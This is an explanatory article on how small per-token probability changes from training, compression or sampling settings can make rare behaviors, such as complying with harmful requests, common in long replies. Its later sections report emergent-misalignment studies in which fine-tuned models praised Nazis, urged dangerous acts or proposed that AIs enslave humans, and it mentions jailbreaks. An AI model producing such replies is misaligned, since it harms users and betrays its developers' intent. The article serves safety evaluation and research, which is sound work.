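# Why slight per-token changes can transform which behaviors a language model typically exhibits

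## From next-token probabilities to behavior

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it. Training, compression and the settings of the software that runs the model all change these probabilities, often only slightly. People who use or test models care about behavior such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request or gives sound medical advice. Probability theory relates token probabilities to such behavior, but the effect of a small change is easy to misjudge because a reply contains hundreds of choices and the change can affect every one of them.

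### Tokens and the probability of a reply

Tokens are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a vocabulary of tokens. The procedure starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab". Merging it reduces the string from eight symbols to five, and a second merge reduces it to three. On a large body of English text, the procedure produces a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. Most common words get their own token, and a text of several paragraphs contains hundreds of tokens.

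A user or developer supplies a prompt, the text the model responds to. From the prompt and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. One token is an end marker, and the reply is complete when the model produces it.

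The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

P(reply) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The product is exact and assumes no independence between tokens, because each factor depends on all the text before it. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings, with the left-to-right product as one way of writing that distribution. This definition is more convenient for questions about behavior because a prompt fixes a distribution over whole replies, and the model draws one of them.

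Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so most calculations use logarithms. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole reply has a probability below one in 10²⁹. Any given long reply is therefore extremely improbable, including the one the model has just written, so questions about what a model "usually does" can hardly be about single replies.

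### A behavior is a set of replies

For testing purposes, a behavior is a set of replies that share a property. Its probability is the sum of those replies' probabilities. For example, suppose a toy model answers a request for an insulting poem about a colleague with a two-token reply. The first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.8 or "Well" with probability 0.2. The second is "no" or "okay", where "okay" stands for delivering the poem. The probability of "no" is 0.95 after "Sorry" and 0.6 after "Well".

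| Reply | Calculation | Probability | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry, no | 0.8 × 0.95 | 0.76 | refuses |
| Sorry, okay | 0.8 × 0.05 | 0.04 | complies |
| Well, no | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.12 | refuses |
| Well, okay | 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.08 | complies |

The model refuses with probability 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88 and complies with probability 0.12. Neither number appears in the next-token distributions, so one has to add up the probabilities of whole replies to get them. A real model has too many possible replies for this, so evaluators estimate the sums by sampling replies and counting the refusals.

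A refusal is a reply that does not deliver what the user asked for, usually because the developer trained the model to turn down such requests. Real refusals vary much more than the toy ones. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 replies from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. They sorted the refusals by whether the model gave no reason or cited a lack of ability, the developer's policy, or the wrongness of the request. They judged each reply by what it delivered, not what it announced, because a model may apologize and then comply, as in the second row of the table. By their count, the models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4%.

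That 4% shows that someone has to decide which replies belong in the set. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its automated judge to count a partial answer as compliance if it includes harmful details, while Li and colleagues treat partial compliance as a separate category. Two evaluators could therefore report different refusal rates for identical replies, so comparing rates before and after a change means little unless the same rule was used both times.

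With the rule fixed, a behavior has a definite probability for each prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply to a given prompt shows the behavior. They found many prompts for which this chance was above zero but below one in a hundred, including prompts that were refused on most samples. Some of those prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to get past a model's safeguards and obtain harmful content. Saying that a model refuses a prompt therefore often means that it refuses nearly every time.

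### Nats, entropy and KL divergence

Differences between two distributions can be measured in nats, the unit of log-probability when using natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. In the toy model, "Sorry" has a surprise (the negative of its log-probability) of 0.22 nats and "Well" has a surprise of 1.61 nats. The gap of 1.39 nats is the logarithm of 4, because "Sorry" is four times as probable. Small shifts are easy to interpret, since adding 0.01 nats to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 1.01.

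Entropy is the average surprise of a token drawn from the model's own distribution. For the first token of the toy model, it is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 0.50 nats. An even split between two tokens would give 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes, and a 99-to-1 split would give 0.06. Low entropy means that one token has nearly all the probability. Over a long reply, the average surprise per token is usually close to the entropy. Information theorists call the set of replies for which this holds the typical set.

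The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is the average log-ratio between the two, taken over samples from the first. Suppose that further training raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers that of "Well" from 0.2 to 0.1. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats.

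Swapping the two distributions gives 0.044 nats, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when they are identical. Because it is an average, it can be modest even when the probability of a rare outcome changes a lot. In this example, "Well" lost half its probability.

KL divergence is the natural measure for language models because it can be split into contributions from each token position. Baptista and colleagues derive that the divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the sum, across positions, of the average divergence between their next-token distributions, with the average taken over texts that the first distribution produces. The same total for a reply can therefore come from hundreds of tiny terms or a few big ones.

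### What training changes

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its scores) to make the tokens in that text more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. It usually keeps the same objective, adjusting the weights to reduce the total surprise of the tokens in the example replies. Many practitioners use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the adjustment to a compact form with far fewer numbers to train. With or without LoRA, the model uses the same weights for every prompt and at every position in a reply, so an adjustment made for the examples can also change probabilities on prompts that look nothing like them.

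One example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task leads to broadly harmful behavior. Betley and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code and got harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored" (cited in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*).

Reinforcement learning works from scores, where fine-tuning works from examples. The model writes replies of its own, a reward function grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The reward may come from human preferences, or, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note, from something a computer can check, such as the correctness of a mathematical proof. In the version that Baptista and colleagues set out,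 the procedure maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model),

where the reference is the model before this stage and β is a positive number that the developer picks. A large β keeps the new model close to the old one; a small β lets it chase reward. The penalty applies to the distribution over whole replies, and nothing in the formula prescribes how the training should spread the permitted change over the tokens.

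### What the sampling settings change

Training fixes the scores, but a decoding rule must still choose a token from them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which makes the reply deterministic in principle, but that reply need not be the most probable one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A leads to two equally likely endings while B leads to only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends on a reply of probability 0.3, although the reply that starts with B has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding can also hide less probable behavior. Applied to the toy model, it produces "Sorry, no" every time, so the compliant replies, which have a total probability of 12%, never appear.

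Temperature, written T, is a number that the software divides all scores by before applying the softmax. The softmax raises e, about 2.72, to the power of each divided score, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are as follows.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
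|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 |

At T = 1 the first two tokens are one nat apart. Halving the temperature doubles the gap to two nats, and raising it to 1.5 shrinks the gap to two thirds of a nat. The order of the tokens never changes. Raising the temperature increases the least likely token's probability by the largest factor, more than ninefold between the first row and the last. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature zero". It is harder to see from the table how temperature affects whole replies, but Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, found repetitive text at low temperatures and incomprehensible text at high ones.

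Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2 and T = 1, the three tokens above get probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and zero. With k = 1, the method is greedy decoding again, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) points out.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The number of tokens kept therefore varies with the shape of the distribution. This addresses a weakness that the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes in top-k, where a fixed k can include gibberish when the distribution is sharp and exclude reasonable choices when it is flat. In the example, p = 0.9 keeps two tokens at T = 1, where their probabilities add up to 0.910, and all three at T = 1.5. Because the cutoff is abrupt, if a slight change in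 the model lowered that sum to 0.899, the third token's probability would jump from zero to about 0.1.

These settings matter for measurement because they affect how the model's probabilities become the replies that an evaluator counts. Zhang and colleagues wanted to sample from the whole distribution, not only the top tokens, so they drew 50 or 100 replies per question with T = 1 and p = 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged. Outside evaluators cannot always choose these settings. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

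Fine-tuning, compression or a new setting may shift a model's next-token probabilities by only a percent or two, a change that is easy to miss when comparing the distributions at a single position in a reply. The shift could still change what the model usually does if it recurs at each of several hundred tokens and always favors the same kind of reply. It could also do so if it is larger at a handful of tokens that determine how the rest of the reply goes, even if it averages almost nothing over the whole reply. If the shift favors no particular behavior, it might leave the model's habits as they were.

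## Why small per-token shifts add up over a long reply

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 55% of the time look much the same over a few tosses. The KL divergence of the biased coin from the fair one is

0.55 × ln(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.5) = 0.005 nats per toss.

In 1,000 tosses, the biased coin produces 550 heads on average and reaches 550 or more about half the time. The fair coin reaches 550 in about one run in 1,150. Probabilities of independent tosses multiply, so their log-ratios add, and 0.005 nats per toss becomes 5 nats over 1,000 tosses. Any particular sequence with 550 heads is therefore about 150 (e⁵) times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one. Over 10,000 tosses, the total is 50 nats. The biased coin still reaches 55% heads about half the time, but the fair coin has about one chance in 10²³ of doing so.

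The log-probabilities of a reply's tokens add up in the same way, so the coin is the simplest model of how a slight change could make a rare kind of reply the usual one. Unlike tosses, though, tokens depend on the tokens before them.

### The typical set

A long random process usually produces outcomes unlike its single most probable one. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Over 20 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.08%. Any given sequence with 14 heads is only 1/161 as probable, but there are 38,760 such sequences, with a combined probability of 19%. Adding the sequences with 13 or 15 heads brings the total above 53%.

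*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the typical set. For sequences of length n and a small tolerance ε, the set contains every sequence whose average surprise per symbol is within ε of the entropy H. When n is large enough, the set has a total probability above 1 − ε and contains roughly e^(nH) sequences. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the average surprise is the mean of many terms, each with expected value H. The all-heads sequence falls outside the set because its average surprise is 0.36 nats per toss, well below the coin's entropy of 0.61.

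However, average surprise cannot distinguish between all outcomes. Every sequence of fair coin tosses has a surprise of 0.69 nats per toss, so a sequence with 550 heads is as typical as one with 500 by this measure. The share of heads, which is also an average over tosses, does show that 550 is unusual. For a language model, the equivalent might be the average of a score for how harmful each piece of a reply is. Large-deviation theory deals with averages of any such score.

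### How quickly an unusual average becomes rare

For coins, the rate of decay comes from counting. About e^(nH(s)) sequences of n tosses have a share s of heads, where H(s) is the entropy of a coin with that bias. If the real coin lands heads with probability p, each of these sequences has a probability of e^(−n[H(s) + KL(s ‖ p)]). Multiplying the two gives

P(share of heads is about s) ≈ e^(−n × KL(s ‖ p)).

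The exponent is zero only when s equals p, so every other share becomes exponentially less probable as n grows. Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula from the binomial distribution in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*. The formula is approximate because it omits factors that change more slowly than an exponential. These factors still matter at 1,000 tosses, where the formula gives one in 150 and the true figure is one in 1,150. At 10,000 tosses the formula is off by a factor of about 23, or about 3 nats, which is small beside an exponent of 50 nats.

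Harald Cramér, a statistician who worked on insurance claims, proved a general version in 1938. Let X be the score of one draw, and let λ(k) be the logarithm of the average of e^(kX). If the draws are independent and a is above the mean score, then

P(average score ≥ a) ≈ e^(−n × I(a)), where I(a) is the largest value of ka − λ(k) over all k.

Half of the proof is short. Whenever the average score reaches a, e^(k × total score) is at least e^(kna), for any positive k. The probability of reaching a is therefore at most the average of e^(k × total score), divided by e^(kna). Because the scores are independent, that average is e^(nλ(k)), so the bound is e^(−n[ka − λ(k)]). The bound is smallest at the k that maximizes the bracketed term, and that maximum is I(a). For the fair coin and a = 0.55, the best k is 0.20 and I(a) is again 0.005.

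The other half must show that the probability is not much smaller than this bound. To do this, *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis* (2024) explains, we reweight the original distribution so that larger values count for more and the mean moves up to a. The formerly rare average is the expected one under the new distribution, and converting back to the original produces the factor e^(−nI(a)). This reweighting is now usually called exponential tilting. Cramér took it from the Esscher transform, according to the commentary in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018), a translation of his paper.

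Sanov's theorem extends the result from one average to the full set of frequencies. If someone throws a die many times, the probability that the observed frequencies fall within a given set of distributions decays exponentially with the number of throws. The decay rate is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the member of the set closest to it. If the frequencies do fall within an unlikely set, they are almost always near that closest member.

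### The cheapest way to change an average

A fair die averages 3.5. There are many ways to load it so that it averages 4.5, and two of them appear below.

| Face | Fair die | Tilted die | Die with extra sixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.240 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.347 | 0.500 |
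| KL from the fair die | 0 | 0.178 | 0.294 |

The tilted die's probabilities are the fair ones multiplied by e^(0.371 × face) and rescaled, so each face is 1.45 times as probable as the one below it. The tilted die diverges much less from the fair die than the die with extra sixes does. If 100 throws of a fair die happened to average 4.5, their frequencies would be roughly 100,000 times as likely to resemble the tilted column as the extra-sixes column.

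No other distribution with the same average is as close to the original. For any new distribution whose average score is a,

KL(new ‖ old) = KL(new ‖ tilted) + ka − λ(k).

The last two terms are the same for every candidate. The first is zero for the tilted distribution and positive for all others.

A slight tilt produces very little divergence. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves that, for small k, the divergence is about k²/2 times the variance of the score. Halving the coin's bias, from 0.55 to 0.525, therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter. A coin at 0.51 would need 25,000 tosses to accumulate 5 nats, compared with 1,000 for the coin at 0.55.

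The log odds between two kinds of sequence change in proportion to the size of the per-token shift. In 1,000 tosses, a fair coin is about 150 times as likely to give 500 heads as 550, while a coin with a 0.55 chance of heads is about 150 times as likely to give 550 as 500. The log odds between the two outcomes therefore differ by 10 nats between the coins, or 0.01 per toss. A coin with a 0.525 chance of heads changes the log odds by half as much, with a quarter of the KL divergence from the fair coin. A small KL divergence per token can therefore accompany a noticeably larger shift in the log odds between two behaviors.

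### Typical replies from a language model

The classical theorem about typical sets assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its rules do not depend on position, and ergodic, meaning that one long sample reveals all its statistics. Language models that end their replies break the second assumption. Meister and colleagues point out that no other token can follow a model's end marker if the end is treated as permanent.

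In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) proved a version that needs neither assumption. It concerns perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text. The logarithm of perplexity is the average surprise per token. For text that the model itself generates, the difference between this average and the average entropy of the next-token distributions it computed while generating the text tends to zero as the text gets longer.

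The proof allows any kind of dependence between tokens. Whatever text came before, the expected surprise of the next token equals the entropy of its distribution, so the difference between surprise and entropy averages zero. Differences at separate positions are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add. If no difference can exceed G in size, the variance of their average over n tokens is at most G²/n. The only condition is a floor on the nonzero token probabilities. The authors suggest 10⁻¹⁰, which limits the surprise of any token to about 23 nats.

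With that floor, the guarantee is weak for replies of ordinary length. At 200 tokens, it allows the average surprise per token to have a standard deviation of 1.6 nats, which is more than the per-token entropy of most text. Real tokens vary far less than the worst case. If a token's surprise typically differs from its expected value by about one nat, the average over 200 tokens differs from its expected value by about 0.07 nats.

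Mudireddy and colleagues checked the theorem on two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They generated texts of 512 tokens with GPT-2 and up to 10,240 tokens with Llama, sampling from the top 100 tokens at each step and recording every distribution. In the runs they plotted, the average surprise stayed within two predicted standard deviations of the average entropy, even where the longest texts became repetitive or ungrammatical. A typical text is therefore not necessarily a good one. When they used Llama to score a magazine article and a text written by another model, the average surprise was several standard deviations too high. It was too low for excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which Llama had evidently memorized.

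The average entropy in the theorem can differ from one reply to the next. A stock refusal might average 0.2 nats per token and a detailed answer 0.6, and both would be typical. So although the theorem rules out an enormous number of texts that the model will almost never write, it does not determine how often the model refuses.

Closeness per token also doesn't guarantee that two models have similar typical replies. Ahmed and Singh discuss a bound on the gap between a model's surprisal on real text and its entropy on its own text. For a fixed divergence per token, the bound grows faster than the length of the text. Even when the divergence per token is only about one over the length, the bound is too loose to rule anything out. However, the bound describes the worst case, and real models may do much better.

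### Reinforcement learning as a tilt

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty seeks a high average reward at a low divergence from the reference model, which is the problem that exponential tilting solves. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the best solution for a given divergence is unique. In the notation of the previous section's penalty, it is

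new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If one reply earns a reward 0.5 higher than another and β is 0.1, the optimum raises its relative probability by 5 nats, or 150-fold. This holds however the tokens depend on each other.

Yang and colleagues needed stronger assumptions to describe long replies. They assumed that the model draws each token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of per-token scores. Under these assumptions, the optimum applies the same small tilt at every position, which divides the permitted divergence evenly among the tokens, and the average reward obeys a large-deviation principle. They acknowledge that real models do not satisfy these assumptions. Because the even spread follows from these assumptions, it is not evidence about where changes occur in real training.

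They also compared the tilt with best-of-N selection, which draws N replies from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The distribution of selected replies diverges from the reference by at most ln N. Under the same assumptions, the two methods give nearly the same distribution per token when the replies are long and N is e raised to the permitted divergence. In one small check, with ten tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three, best-of-3 selection gave average token frequencies very close to those of the tilt.

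Actual training may stop far from the optimum. Suppose a model shows a behavior once in a billion replies. Rewarding that behavior has no direct effect if it never appears in the replies graded during training. Yang and colleagues show that any model with the permitted divergence and nearly optimal reward must be close to the tilted one, but this result doesn't cover a training run that falls well short of the optimal reward.

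### From one in a billion to one in three

Safety training makes unwanted replies atypical, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, and pushes them toward the tails of the distribution. Suppose that for some prompt a behavior has odds of one in a billion, and that all replies are 200 tokens long. A later change to the model then favors replies that show the behavior by 0.1 nats per token over replies that do not. The total is 20 nats, and e²⁰ is about 485 million, so the new odds are

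10⁻⁹ × 4.85 × 10⁸ = 0.49.

Odds of 0.49 correspond to a probability of 0.49/1.49, or 33%. The effect of the same shift depends heavily on the length of the reply.

| Length in tokens | Total shift in nats | New probability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 7 in a billion |
| 50 | 5 | 1.5 in 10 million |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 200 | 20 | 33% |
| 250 | 25 | 98.6% |
| 300 | 30 | 99.99% |

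The size of the shift matters just as much. At 200 tokens, a shift of 0.05 nats per token makes the behavior appear in one reply in 45,000, so an evaluator who sampled 1,000 replies would probably see none. A shift of 0.08 raises the rate to 1%, and a shift of 0.13 raises it to 99%. A shift of 0.01 nats, or about one percent per token, would leave the rate at 7 in a billion, and a reply would need more than 2,000 tokens for that shift to make the behavior as likely as not. Only measurements on fine-tuned models can show which of these cases is realistic.

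### The least change that would be enough

The example also works in reverse. Given how far a new model has moved from the old one, one can calculate the largest possible rise in a behavior. The calculation uses the data-processing inequality, one of the standard facts listed in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026), by which sorting outcomes into groups can never increase a KL divergence. If one sorts replies only by whether they show the behavior, whose probability rises from α to η, then

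KL(new ‖ old) ≥ η × ln(η/α) + (1 − η) × ln((1 − η)/(1 − α)).

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this formula to argue that teaching a model to solve mathematics problems it rarely gets right forces a large change in its distribution. For a rise from one in a billion to 33%, the right-hand side is 6.1 nats per reply, or 0.031 nats per token over 200 tokens. This per-token figure is much smaller than the 0.1-nat shift because KL divergence averages over everything the new model writes, and two thirds of its replies still do not show the behavior.

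A derivation in *ThinkSafe* (2026) shows when a model can reach this minimum. The full divergence equals the right-hand side plus two terms, which measure how much the distribution has changed among the replies that show the behavior and among those that do not. Both terms are zero if, within each group, the change multiplies the probability of every reply by the same factor. Tilting by a reward of 1 for the behavior and 0 otherwise does this. With β = 0.05, such a reward multiplies the odds by e²⁰, as in the example.

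Extreme rarity protects less than one might expect against a behaviour becoming common. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) calculates the divergence needed to overturn a model's usual choice between two options, which rises ever more steeply as the probability of that choice approaches one. Reaching an even split takes 0.5 nats if the model makes its usual choice 90% of the time, 1.6 nats if it does so 99% of the time, and 9.7 nats if it makes the other choice once in a billion times. Each additional factor of ten in rarity adds only about 1.15 nats to the total for the whole reply, and a long reply can accumulate that through very small per-token shifts.

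Suppose an evaluator finds a divergence of 0.001 nats per token, or 0.2 nats over 200 tokens. The inequality then rules out a rise in the behavior's probability from one in a billion to 33%, but it allows a rise to 1.3%. At the same divergence per token, it allows a rise to 11% over 2,000 tokens. These figures are upper limits, and most changes of that size would not make the behavior more likely at all.

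Pinsker's inequality, a cruder method, would miss most of this. It turns a divergence of 0.2 nats into a limit of 32 percentage points on how far the rate of any behavior can move, which is of little use for a behavior that starts near zero. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, criticize such single-number bounds for this reason and replace them with a curve that gives the highest possible new rate for each old rate. One constructs the curve by ranking replies by the ratio of their new to their old probability and collecting them from the top until their combined old probability reaches a given old rate. Their combined new probability is then the highest new rate possible for any behavior with that old rate. Estimating the curve from samples gets harder as the largest ratio grows, and ordinary sampling from the old model would not work for ratios of e²⁰.

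### When shifts do not add up

The same small bias can change the probabilities of two similarly rare events by very different amounts. With a fair coin, "at least 550 heads in 1,000 tosses" has a probability of about one in 1,150, and "heads on each of the first ten tosses" has a probability of one in 1,024. With a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the first rises to about one in two and the second to only one in 395. By Kulynych and Asoodeh's ranking, the first event gains as much as any event of its rarity can, because it includes the sequences that the bias favors most. The second involves only ten tosses, so the bias accumulates little, as it does in a one-sentence refusal, which has few tokens.

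A shift of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 200 tokens only if it consistently favors the same behavior. If its sign varied at random from token to token, the total would typically be about 1.4 nats in either direction, which changes the reply's probability by a factor of about four. Text that was almost certain under the old model also has little room to become more likely, since a token with a probability of 0.98 can gain only 0.02 nats.

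The shift must also favor enough of the replies that make up the behavior. Suppose that replies holding a thousandth of the behavior's old probability each gain 20 nats and the rest gain nothing. The behavior's probability then rises from one in a billion to about one in 2,000. The average gain in log-probability is only 0.0001 nats per token, because a few large gains contribute far more to a sum of probabilities than to an average of logarithms. For the same reason, measuring the average gain on examples of the behavior from the old model understates how much more common the behavior has become. Measuring it on examples from the new model overstates the increase, because those examples favor the replies that gained most.

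An average over all replies hides even more. In the one-in-a-billion example, replies without the behavior lose only about 0.4 nats each, or 0.002 per token, and nearly all of the old model's replies are of this kind. An evaluator who scored the old model's replies with both models would find an average difference of 0.002 nats per token, even though a third of the new model's replies show the behavior. An average over prompts can also mislead if the behavior gains 0.1 nats per token on some prompts and loses as much on others.

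Per-token shifts still add up when tokens depend on each other, but the dependence makes extrapolation risky. Each shift depends on the text before it, and a changed model soon writes text that the old one would not have written, so the shift over the first 20 tokens is a poor guide to the shift over the next 180. Burenev and colleagues describe a theorem by Gärtner and Ellis that extends Cramér's result to dependent variables. The theorem requires a long-run version of λ(k) that is finite and smooth near zero, and they note that finding this function is the hard part for any system.

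### Accumulation and branching

Burenev and colleagues give an example in which that requirement fails. They take an average of many independent random terms with mean zero and add one extra number, +1 or −1, chosen once with equal probability. The result settles near +1 in half of the runs and near −1 in the other half, and both values remain typical however many terms are averaged. A branch token plays a similar role in a language model's reply, because it largely determines which behavior the rest of the reply shows.

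Accumulation and branching can each produce the same rise from one in a billion to 33%. For accumulation, suppose that the model gives a piece of harmful advice in full only if it continues without changing course at each of 200 tokens. If the probability of continuing is 0.902 each time, the model completes the advice about once in a billion replies. Raising that probability to 0.9944, a gain of just under 0.1 nats per token, raises the rate to 33%. For branching, suppose that a single opening token commits the model to the advice and that its probability rises from one in a billion to 0.33. The log-odds rise by 20 nats at that token and don't change at the other 199, so the average change is again 0.1 nats per token.

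| | Accumulation | Branching |
|---|---|---|
| Rate after the change | 33% | 33% |
| Rate if one undoes the change at one ordinary token | 30% | 33% |
| Rate if one undoes the change at the opening token | 30% | 1 in a billion |
| Rate if one undoes the change at the last 100 tokens | 1 in 55,000 | 33% |
| KL divergence per reply | 9.8 nats | 6.1 nats |

Branching reaches the minimum divergence because it leaves the rest of each reply unchanged. Accumulation produces more divergence in this example because it also changes where the unsuccessful replies turn away from the behavior.

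A less extreme case is probably more relevant in practice. If a change raises the probability of a harmful opening from 1% to 50%, the log-odds at that token move by 4.6 nats. Averaged over 200 tokens, this is 0.023 nats per token, and over 2,000 tokens it is 0.0023. If the opening settles what follows, the behavior appears in half of the replies at either length. One can therefore learn about accumulation from a per-token average, but little about branching without also knowing where the shift occurred.

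The two routes can also combine when a reward adds a small amount for every token of a reply that shows some behavior, and an early token determines whether the reply will show it. In Burenev and colleagues' example, tilting by only 0.01 per term over 200 terms multiplies the odds of +1 against −1 by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the probability of +1 from 50% to 98%. The tilt is spread over the whole sequence, but most of its effect is on a single choice. A language model that reached the optimum of such a reward would likewise raise the early token's probability according to all the reward that usually follows from it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead tilts each next-token distribution separately to make suppressed failures more frequent, without taking later tokens into account. Finding out which route a real change follows requires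 comparing the two models position by position.

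## Fine-tuning on bad advice: the size of the shift and the rate of misaligned replies

The examples so far used invented shifts, but researchers have measured real ones in work on emergent misalignment. For one group of fine-tuned models, they recorded how much probability per token harmful replies had gained and how often the models wrote such replies. About three in ten replies were harmful, whereas multiplying the gain per token by the length of a reply would predict that nearly all of them would be.

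### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues posted the original finding in February 2025, and *Nature* published a version of it in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 simple coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. A typical request was for a function that copies a file, and nothing in the data indicated that the code was unsafe, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did, according to a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

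The researchers then asked neutral, open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for, and sampled replies at temperature 1. Some replies praised Nazis, recommended dangerous activities or proposed that AIs enslave humans. On eight questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned replies about 20% of the time, and the original almost never did. However, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley and colleagues had picked those eight afterwards because they brought out interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was 6%.

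The rate of misaligned replies varied widely between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. Owain Evans, a co-author, said in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4.1 had substantially higher rates than GPT-4o. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model.

Comparison models helped narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code for the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did a model whose training requests asked for insecure code, for instance to test a security scanner. Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the replies in this model's training set are identical to those in the original insecure-code set, so both models learned to write the same code and only the requests differed. A jailbroken model, which had learned to comply with harmful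 requests, gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions than the insecure-code model, which still refused most harmful requests. The amount of data also mattered. The Decoder reports that 500 distinct examples produced little misalignment and 6,000 produced a lot.

A misalignment rate of a few percent is weak evidence that harmful training data caused the misalignment. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences or on scatological ones. By the usual criteria, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent replies, respectively, were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment with insecure code. Attributing such rates to harmful content requires a control model trained on matching harmless data.

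### Bad medical, financial and sports advice

Models trained on insecure code often gave incoherent answers to ordinary questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) therefore had other language models write three data sets of fluent but harmful plain-language advice, on medicine, personal finance and extreme sports. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) reports that the medical set has 7,049 questions. Models trained on the new data were more coherent and gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, although the Llama and Gemma models stayed below 10% with the sports data.

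Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a matched control for the sports data in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four open models with seven to nine billion weights on the harmful answers and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. Models trained on the harmful answers gave misaligned replies 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with at most 0.46% for those trained on the safe answers.

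Most of these studies use another language model as a judge, which scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. These cutoffs are arbitrary, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when researchers rescore the same replies with a different judge or threshold. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, all 36 of their test runs stayed on the same side of their 6% danger line, but small differences in rates between studies still mean little.

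### Measuring the shift and the rate in the same models

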